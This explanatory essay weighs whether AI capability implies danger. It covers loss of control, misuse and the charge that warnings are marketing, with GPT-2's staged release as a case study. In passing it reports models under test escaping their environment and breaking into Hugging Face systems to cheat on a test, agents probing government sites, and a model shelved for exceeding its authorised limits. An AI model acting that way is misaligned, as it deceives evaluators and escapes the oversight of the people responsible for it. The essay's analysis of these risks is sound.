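# Whether a capable AI system is for that reason a dangerous one

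## What is the argument from capability to danger?

The argument from capability to danger is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system threatens people because of what it can do and because they might lose control of it. Many public warnings about AI contain some version of this argument, often in a single sentence that leaves out the steps between capability and danger. The systems are general-purpose AI models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data and can then handle many kinds of task. Increasingly, they are agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a programmer's terminal.

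### From Turing to the gorillas

The short form of the argument is older than the technology. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 BBC radio talk, the British mathematician Alan Turing asked his listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible and to consider the consequences. He thought the machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." Turing gave no reason why a machine with greater intelligence would take control, and pointed instead to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, where the idea already appears.

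Nine years later, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave some of the missing reasons in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. A machine may finish its work long before its operators understand how it works, so their criticism comes too late to help. If nobody can step in once the machine is running, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. This argument is less dramatic than Turing's but much harder to dismiss, because it requires only a fast process and a badly chosen goal, not a machine cleverer than its owner.

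The best-known modern version compares humans with gorillas. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made it in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans. Russell writes of gorillas today that "their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." He calls this the gorilla problem, and does not want humanity to be in the same position with superintelligent machines.

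The comparison between humans and gorillas shows that one species' survival can come to depend on another's choices without any hostility between them. People who clear the gorillas' forests do it because they want the land, and the gorillas' physical strength has not protected them. But a species can depend on another without being harmed by it, and some people spend their careers protecting gorillas. The comparison also rests on assumptions that a critic may reject.

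The gorilla comparison assumes that humans became dominant because of their intelligence, but numbers, language and knowledge handed down over generations may explain as much. A lone human in the forest would not dominate gorillas. The comparison also assumes that the stronger party has aims of its own. Humans had an evolved appetite for food and territory, but whether an AI system has anything comparable is the point in dispute. Finally, gorillas never had the chance to design, test or switch off the first humans, whereas developers do all of this with AI systems, though this is reassuring only while the tests and the switch work.

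### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system is very capable.
2. People may fail to keep control of it.
3. Outside their control, it would act against their interests.
4. It could do so with serious effect.
5. So the system is dangerous.

A demonstration of capability, however impressive, establishes only the argument's first premise. The gorilla comparison gives some support to the claim that a capable system could have serious effects, but it assumes without support that the system would act against people's interests.

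More careful versions of the argument contain more steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the case for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises: (1) powerful systems that act as agents become possible and affordable to build; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that do what people want than to build ones that don't but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of these faulty systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) the problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost its power; and (6) that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. The premise about incentives, which has no counterpart in the everyday argument, explains why anyone would use a risky system. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) takes Carlsmith's argument as its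 model and separates the claims that systems will have the wrong goals, that they will seek power to achieve them, and that they will succeed. A system could have the wrong goals without seeking or gaining power.

Carlsmith attached rough subjective probabilities to his premises and arrived at about 5 per cent overall. The figure is low largely because it is the product of several probabilities. Suppose that each of the four premises listed above has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, so the conclusion can be more likely false than true even when every premise is plausible.

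Pointing out that a premise lacks proof does not refute the argument, because a thing can be dangerous without being likely to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A 5 per cent chance of a very large harm is a serious risk by that definition. A critic therefore has to show that a premise is very improbable or that the resulting harm would be small. Defenders, in turn, have to mean more by "may fail to keep control" than that failure is conceivable.

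### Five terms and a locksmith

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing five things that are easy to distinguish in an ordinary case, such as that of a locksmith who can open any door in town.

A locksmith's *capability* is what she can do when she tries or when someone directs her to, whether or not she ever does it. *Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a human choosing or approving its steps. A locksmith has little autonomy if she opens only the door that a customer points to, and a lot if the council tells her to keep the town's locks in order and then leaves her alone.

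*Intent* is the goal that best explains what a system does. Using the word doesn't imply that the system is conscious or malicious. A neighbour who sees the locksmith leave a dark house at two in the morning might think she was fixing a burst pipe or stealing the silver. To decide which, the neighbour needs to know more, such as whether she rang the owner, whether the water is off, and where the silver is now. *Propensity*, the measurable stand-in for intent, is how often a system behaves in a given way under given conditions. For the locksmith, it might be how many houses she enters uninvited out of every hundred she passes alone at night with her tools. The definition includes the conditions because the number may well fall when she thinks somebody is watching.

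Finally, *affordances* are the tools, permissions and access she gets from her surroundings, such as picks, a van, a permit and a list of which owners are on holiday. Without them she is just as skilled but can do much less with her skill.

An honest locksmith and a burglar have the same skill, but people are willing to live next door to the locksmith because of what they believe about the other four items. Concluding "we are in danger" from "she can open any door" ignores all four.

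Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction. They say an AI system escapes human control in earnest only if it has the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. They divide the environment into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can access, and what it is permitted to do. An agent with a cloud computing account has opportunities to undermine control that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model.

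### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

The locksmith can become a menace in two different ways. A burglar may hire her, or she may stop answering to anyone. The first corresponds to misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm. The second corresponds to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop the system. The argument from misuse doesn't assume that people lose control or that the system turns against them, because whoever gives orders to a perfectly obedient system can use all of its capability.

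Writers define "loss of control" more or less strictly, and the differences affect the argument. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Their glossary has a slightly milder wording, "no clear path to regaining control". A stolen model that obeys the thief is still under somebody's control, so it falls under misuse. The two categories can overlap, since a person could also order a system to put itself beyond anyone's control.

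Looser uses of "loss of control" are common, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) collects a range of them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, regardless of how hard it would be to regain. Some researchers mean a sudden escape from a laboratory, while others mean a gradual process in which society relies more and more on AI until nobody exercises real oversight. Bengio and colleagues call the gradual process "passive" loss of control and treat it separately. In the safety engineering that Barrett and colleagues draw on, control is lost as soon as a system operates outside its safety constraints. An agent that leaves its test environment for an afternoon has escaped control by that standard, but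 not by the stricter one if its operators can shut it down without great difficulty. The degrees of lost control between these two standards need a separate scale.

Most authors in that literature treat loss of control as a hazard, a state that may lead to harm, but others count it as a harm in itself, whatever follows. Anyone who takes the second view can stop at the premise about control, without showing that the system would act against people or achieve much if it did. This makes the argument much easier to make, so it matters whether a writer has assumed the second view without saying so.

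Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users want, and it can exist while people remain firmly in control. In August 2026 Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, as when it obediently helps a malicious user with a harmful task. Musheno's example of a misaligned model that isn't dangerous is one that breaks rules in an attempt to be helpful. That example is a little weak, since how much damage the model does depends on which rules it breaks. Bengio and colleagues describe a better one, an experiment in which an agent learned the wrong goal but put nobody at risk. Researchers trained the agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and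 when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Danger and misalignment can also occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Musheno sees the episode as the two risks multiplying each other. He also calls it loss of control, which fits the looser senses of the phrase. The stricter sense requires regaining control to be extremely costly or impossible.

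### Where the objections land

Four replies to the argument recur, and each strikes at a different premise.

The objection that AI "is only a tool" denies that people would lose control of it. Wiener addressed this objection in 1960, describing it as the view of "the man in the street" that a machine made by man must stay open to human interference at any time. He answered with the draughts programs of his day, which learned from their own games and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. The example proves that a maker may fail to foresee what a machine will do, but not that he cannot unplug it, and for that Wiener had to rely on his argument from speed. The objection also does not address misuse, since people can misuse a tool they control.

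One objection to the premise that a capable AI system would act against human interests is that the system wants nothing. The science writer Michael Shermer, quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), holds that most forecasts of doom rest on a false analogy between human nature and computer nature, because people have emotions and computers do not. *AI Risk Skepticism* replies that a mind unlike ours would be less predictable and so more worrying. This only partly answers the objection, since unpredictable behaviour is not the same as hostile behaviour. Russell (2023) gives a better answer in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a United States Senate subcommittee. He argues that the problem is competence, and gives the example of a person who loses at chess to a stronger program, which wins without feeling anything. The example makes consciousness irrelevant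 to the dispute, but it does not explain where a conflict of aims would come from, because somebody gave the program an objective opposed to the human player's. One proposed source is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give a system reason to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on.

Someone who objects that "It could not get far" accepts all of that but denies that the effect would be serious. CSIS compares the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor to a gate, and the skills, money, materials and access the actor needs to reach it to a ladder. AI adds rungs, but seldom all of them. A model can explain uranium enrichment, for example, but cannot supply centrifuges. Musheno cites two results from biology that show how large the gap between skill and effect may be. In one study, non-experts with a leading AI model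 had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work itself. The objection is therefore strong where harm requires materials and physical work. It is much weaker in computer security, where the whole operation takes place online and a model may complete most of the steps by itself.

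The remaining objection denies the opening premise by claiming that the power is invented. Russell, though alarmed about AI, gives evidence in his testimony for a modest form of this objection. His group found that Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player lose to an average player who adopts an unusual but legal style. He concludes that apparently superhuman performance may sometimes be an illusion that breaks down in situations unlike the training data. The harsher form of the objection is that companies exaggerate what their systems can do because fear helps sell them, and that critics who repeat the exaggeration in order to condemn it, a habit known as criti-hype, contribute to those sales.

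## Are warnings of dangerous AI a sales pitch?

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also publish some of the most alarming warnings about them, and many critics think the warnings help to sell the systems. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are each hoping for a trillion-dollar share offering. A company seeking that much capital has to be selling something immensely powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Such a technology also sounds as if it could easily answer a customer's emails. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He writes that the risks may be real and the talk of doom would still be part of the sale, "intentional or not".

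A frightening product can also make its maker look like the only company that can be trusted with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of marketing through fear in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to a few organisations because of its skill at finding security flaws. Altman called the restriction "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to telling people that you are about to drop a bomb on them and then offering them a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI within a small group.

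The political version of the charge is regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its industry's rules to its own advantage. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as 404 Media reported. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. A large company can afford lawyers and safety teams that a small competitor can't, so even a burdensome rule may leave the large company better off. Sacks's charge is therefore more plausible for rules that every start-up must follow than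 for rules that bind only the biggest developers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is more concerned that the warnings distract from existing harms. She told the BBC, in remarks reproduced in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), that they are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She says that while the public worries about a machine that destroys humanity, it overlooks environmental damage and exploited workers. An essay in The Wire Science argues that this suits the companies because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs them far less than repairing the harm their products already do.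 Jack Stilgoe, a specialist in science policy at University College London, also worries about the effect on regulation. Prospect quotes him as writing that if governments write rules for an imagined future, "we lose sight of where the real power lies".

In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times, Bloomberg technology columnist Parmy Olson offers an explanation for why a company would advertise its product by admitting that it is dangerous. Studies going back to the 1940s show that speakers are more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people, when they admit weaknesses in their own case. This research supports only part of her argument, because a company that says its model might overpower mankind is also boasting about the model's power, whereas a car maker who admits that his car is slow is only conceding a weakness.

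### Criti-hype

Critics can end up promoting a company's technology for it. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, called this criti-hype in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) summarises criti-hype as criticism that both depends on the hype around a technology and adds to it. The critic accepts the company's claims about what the product does but judges it terrible rather than wonderful.

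*To Be, Or Not To Be?* uses the example of emotion recognition, software that its sellers claim can read people's feelings from their faces. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. But the software may not be able to read emotions at all, and his worry supported the sellers' main claim. That support could speed up sales in places where the law doesn't protect people, such as workplaces, where the software's errors could harm employees. In terms the paper borrows, the critic attends to "wishful worries" about a mythical machine and neglects the "actual agonies" that the real one causes. Vinsel later discussed criti-hype on a Vice podcast about AI doom.

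"Criti-hype" is a useful label for criticism of emotion recognition because there are independent reasons to doubt the product. Without such reasons, the label does little to show that a warning is wrong. A pacifist who warned in 1935 that bombers could destroy cities was right, even though the aircraft industry said the same about its own products. Accusing a critic of spreading hype therefore requires evidence that the machine is less powerful than claimed.

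### Profit, belief and truth

Someone who calls a warning a sales pitch may mean that the speaker profits from it, that the speaker doesn't believe it, or that it is false. People often switch between these claims without noticing.

A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof is about to fail will make money if she believes him. He might be lying or mistaken, but he might also be right, and his financial interest doesn't show which. The homeowner would be foolish to conclude from his warning that her roof is sound, or to order a new one on his word alone. She should have it inspected by someone who won't profit from the repair.

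A company's financial interest in warning about AI matters because it might give the same warning if the danger weren't real. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader puts the chance that some danger from an AI system is real at 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4. A company with shares to sell would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real, and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. The warning is then 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 4, or about 27 per cent, so the reader should be slightly more worried than before.

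A speaker with nothing to gain, by comparison, would give the warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 15 per cent of the time if it weren't. Her warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, so it would raise the reader's estimate of the probability of danger from 20 per cent to 60. The company's interest therefore takes away most of its credibility. Its warning would be evidence of safety only if companies warned *more* often when there was no danger. Even if Serazio is right and companies would talk this way in any case, the warning is equally likely either way and the reader stays at 20 per cent.

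Suppose an independent laboratory then tests the system and gets a result that is eight times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Multiplying the reader's odds of 1.5 to 4 by 8 gives 12 to 4, or a probability of 75 per cent. If she had ignored the company, the test alone would have taken her to 67 per cent. She therefore loses little by ignoring interested parties, provided that somebody runs the test.

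The accusers also have a stake, so their claims deserve the same caution. Altman was talking about a competitor, and Olson points out that he himself had said "We face existential risk" in 2023. Sacks invests in technology companies. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic against Sacks as "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in the company, according to Fortune (2025). These three men all have a stake and disagree with each other, so having a stake can't be enough to refute a claim.

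### The Coxon resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the charge that people who warn about AI don't believe what they say. On 8 September 2026 the 27-year-old researcher announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that people who build AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". The thread had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026).

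Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines. He said that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he didn't say the work was fake.

Coxon's best evidence of good faith is that, by his account, he left Anthropic before receiving any shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees receive them after six months and he left after four, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns a stake in OpenAI, but that doesn't settle the question, because he would profit if his warning worked as advertising for the whole industry and lose if it led to a halt.

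Others looked for a different motive. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) repeats a commentator's claim that Coxon had been at Anthropic for less than two months. If so, he was further from receiving his shares and gave up a little less by leaving. Townhall also reports that he had held a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation concerned with the long-term future, that campaigners against AI risk shared his post within minutes, and that he had arranged a newspaper feature beforehand. Coxon said "Not at all" when asked on television whether he had worked with outside groups. Townhall concedes that none of this necessarily disproves what he said.

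Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher who wants to build human-level AI and is dismissive of predictions of doom, goes further. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he alleges that the resignation was part of an organised campaign by effective altruists, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and in which many people worry about AI. He argues that Coxon's work inside the companies did not produce his fears, because he held them before he trained a large model. That is a fair point, because someone who arrives expecting danger is more likely to see it. But Goertzel also thinks that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", and if it is, Coxon's warning was not a sales pitch.

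Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", Stanciuc reports. That admission is a very poor way to advertise Anthropic as the only safe developer. According to *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI s varováním*, on the Czech site Computertrends, Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and is worried about later systems that improve themselves. His estimate is a personal guess about systems that nobody has built, so customers can learn little from it about the model on sale.

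Then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and, as paddo observes, published a plan to keep building. Many people take this as proof of bad faith, because they think anyone who believed the warning would stop. Coxon had anticipated the objection in his thread, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed in translation in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not taken in the scale of the risk, while those at Anthropic understand it but expect a less careful rival to get there first if they slow down. Someone who holds both of those beliefs can keep building without contradicting himself. But the same reasoning is convenient for a person who is getting rich, so a company's continued building is weak evidence of what its staff believe.

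Coxon also claimed that senior people tone down their fears in public to sound reasonable. If that is true, the companies are doing the opposite of what the sales theory predicts, but outsiders can't check what executives say in private.

However, a sincere warning can still be wrong. Prospect suggests that the industry has described its own work as brilliant and dangerous for so long that it has come to believe it. The warnings also can't be treated as independent, because Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei worked at the same company, saw many of the same results and presumably talked to each other. In the invented example, multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of them would raise the reader's estimate from 20 per cent to about 46, but this would be double counting if all three were relying on the same evidence.

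### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Turing and Wiener gave their warnings long before there were AI companies to invest in, so a sales motive can't explain the idea itself. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. According to Prospect, he told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Hinton's view deserves more weight than a press release, for the reason given in the odds example. But he has been close to this technology for his whole career, and Bender objects to news coverage that treats only insiders, whether excited or afraid, as experts.

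Academic papers may also offer disinterested warnings, but their arguments are often weak. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases in September 2024 and reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or future. They found bold claims that were "often unsubstantiated", including speculative calculations of when a tipping point would come. Many papers defined dangerous AI by consciousness or self-awareness, which nobody knows how to observe in a machine. Few discussed the companies, infrastructure and politics that any such future would depend on.

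The review's finding is more direct evidence about whether the warnings are true than anything about share offerings. But its search was done almost two years before the Hugging Face break-in, so it covers none of the evidence from the incidents of 2026.

### What the companies gave up

People can easily say things that are untrue, so economists pay more attention to costly signals, acts that a person would be unlikely to perform if the message behind them were untrue. Several acts in 2026 may qualify. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models again, the Associated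 Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

Pauses like these are weak evidence that the company fears human extinction, even though they cost money, especially with competitors close behind. Two weeks is a short time, and both pauses followed embarrassing incidents, when a company that feared only lawsuits and politicians would also have had reason to pause.

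GPT-6.1 Astra is a more telling case. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release to the public in October. When a company holds back a model for being too powerful, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, the decision makes the product look impressive. This time, OpenAI's reported reason was that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. That is hard to explain as marketing, because no business wants to give its files and passwords to such an agent. However, outsiders know of the tests only through the company and the press. The case supports the claim that a particular model misbehaves, which is much narrower than Coxon's claim.

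Selective disclosure, however, is a reason to be suspicious of the warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* explains that developers work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on later ones, so they often warn about progress that nobody else can see. They may well know something worth hearing, but they also choose what to show. Computertrends relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic refused to let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The refusal may reflect pressure from the American administration to keep models away from foreign state bodies, but nobody has confirmed this. Whatever the reason, a company that turns testers away is withholding the kind of evidence that raised the reader's estimate in the odds example from 27 to 75 per cent.

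### Does fear sell?

The sales theory depends on fear being good for business, and Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The advertisements he describes promote AI for organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter or composing a eulogy. If fear attracted ordinary customers, companies would probably use more of it in their advertising. Serazio could reply that the commercials are for households and the talk of extinction is for investors. That version of the theory is more plausible, but it leaves out how the same talk affects voters.

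Serazio writes that AI is "deeply unpopular", citing a Pew Research Center survey. According to Axios, AI companies were "in full panic" over public dislike of AI and data centres even before Coxon's post. Within two days of the post, Representative Ted Lieu was again calling for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for other senators. Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence. Even Ted Cruz, who usually argues for beating China in the AI race, said that guardrails were necessary. An established company might welcome a licensing scheme that kept start-ups out, but it's hard to see why it would want a moratorium on the data centres it needs.

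It is uncertain how strongly fear of extinction moves the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see a connection to their own lives. They say concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Coxon's thread drew an enormous audience ten months later, but a few days of attention isn't the sustained mobilisation they had in mind.

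None of this research tests whether a warning makes a product seem more capable, though the idea is plausible. Trippenbach and colleagues measured public concern, and the research Olson cites is about admitting weaknesses. To test the idea, an experimenter would describe the same AI system to two groups of buyers or investors, add a warning of catastrophe for one group, and ask both how powerful they think the system is and what they would pay for it.

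Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which already concerned them more. Fabrizio Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

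This is strong evidence against the idea that a frightened public forgets present harms. It doesn't answer all of Bender and Stilgoe's concerns, because people can worry about two problems more easily than a parliament can legislate on both. The critics whom Bareis and colleagues cite complain about research money, regulators' time and legislatures' agendas. A survey of newspaper readers can't show whether a committee spent its year on superintelligence and never discussed data centres' water use.

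## What did outside tests find when companies called a model too dangerous to release?

When a company withholds a model because it is too dangerous, other people can eventually check that claim. OpenAI made such a claim about GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic made one about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both now at Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2.

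Both companies worried mainly about misuse, so neither claim depends on a model escaping or having aims of its own. Checking such a claim means finding out whether the model can do what the company fears and whether it would give criminals anything they couldn't already get elsewhere.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a program that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and the full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It could write a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI feared people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). So the company withheld the full model, training data and training code, and published a version less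 than a tenth of the size.

OpenAI's claims in the post were more modest than their reputation. The company did not use the words "too dangerous to release", and it wrote of its decision to withhold the full model that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It reported that GPT-2 wrote a reasonable passage only about half the time, even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to give people more time to discuss what such systems would mean.

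Many researchers thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who work on language reacted mostly negatively. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get into the news. The two complaints support each other, because nobody needs protection from an unremarkable model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

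OpenAI then released the model in stages. In May, it released a version with about 350 million parameters and began sharing the larger versions with selected partners. It released a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, a worrying result from a partner or malicious use of the August version could still have changed the plan. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by then OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model.

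The partners' tests showed that GPT-2 could do at least some of what OpenAI feared. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. OpenAI treated the small gain over the August version as a reason to publish the full model, since it would add little to what was already available. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies gave GPT-2 extra training on extremist writing, and the model then produced synthetic propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

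But OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2. People had discussed using it for spam and phishing, but the company saw no code, instructions or actual cases. The following year, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, described what OpenAI had seen on forums where people trade malware and plan fraud. There was a good deal of talk about misuse after GPT-2's release, then fewer experiments and "no successful deployments". The talk rose and fell with press coverage of language models.

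OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts about well-organised groups, some of them state-backed, because such groups don't discuss their plans on open forums. The analysts saw no discernible change in these groups' operations. Although GPT-2 could produce propaganda, they judged that language models might not be worth much investment, because nobody had shown convincingly that the models wrote better than existing methods and because it was still hard to control what they wrote about.

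Nearly all of this evidence reached the public through OpenAI, which also chose the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that, under such an arrangement, outside auditors who publish unflattering results may fear losing early access to the next model. It proposes that a neutral board decide who gets to test a model during a staged release. Nothing suggests that Cornell or Middlebury held anything back, and Middlebury's findings were hardly flattering. Even so, OpenAI controlled much of the evidence people used to judge its claim.

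### False, premature or heeded?

The lack of visible harm from GPT-2 has at least three possible explanations. The warning may have been false or premature, or people may have heeded it and so prevented the harm.

The possibility that people heeded the warning is the easiest to check, because OpenAI eventually released the full model. If withholding it had prevented a surge in fake text, the surge should have come after November 2019, when anyone could download it. OpenAI kept monitoring in the following months and still found no successful misuse. The five replications also make it unlikely that a determined group was waiting for OpenAI's copy. The delay may have helped people prepare, but not by much. OpenAI released a detector with the full model that caught about 95 per cent of its output, but said this was too inaccurate to rely on alone.

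The difficulty of detection also weakens the evidence that no harm occurred, because experts who struggle to recognise machine-written text will miss some of the campaigns that use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten groups ran campaigns with GPT-2 and that OpenAI had a one in ten chance of noticing each of them. The chance that it noticed none would be 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. Finding no campaigns therefore rules out widespread use of fake text, but not use by a few groups. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

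Sam Altman now thinks the warning was probably false. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from around spring 2025, he said that "probably the model was totally safe, but we didn't know". He regretted some of OpenAI's language and understood why people took it for hype and fear-mongering, but denied that this was the intention. His account is believable because the original post contains many doubts, though it also suits his interests, since OpenAI now sells far more powerful models.

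Clark prefers to call such warnings premature. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a 2024 essay in which he argues that the risks people forecast will happen at some point, provided that the forecasters understand the technology. But he thinks they have a poor record of judging when the harm will come, how widespread it will be and how severe. By the time he wrote, a person could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20. He also thinks that getting the timing wrong does harm, because governments rarely give back powers they take in response to an imagined future.

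"Premature" best describes the GPT-2 warning, but the word shouldn't excuse it. Anyone whose prediction fails can say it was early, and nobody can prove him wrong if he never gave a date. OpenAI did at least name a condition. It said that misuse would become more likely once the text was more reliable and coherent, and researchers can measure both. The evidence favours the researchers who said GPT-2 itself wasn't dangerous to publish.

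### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

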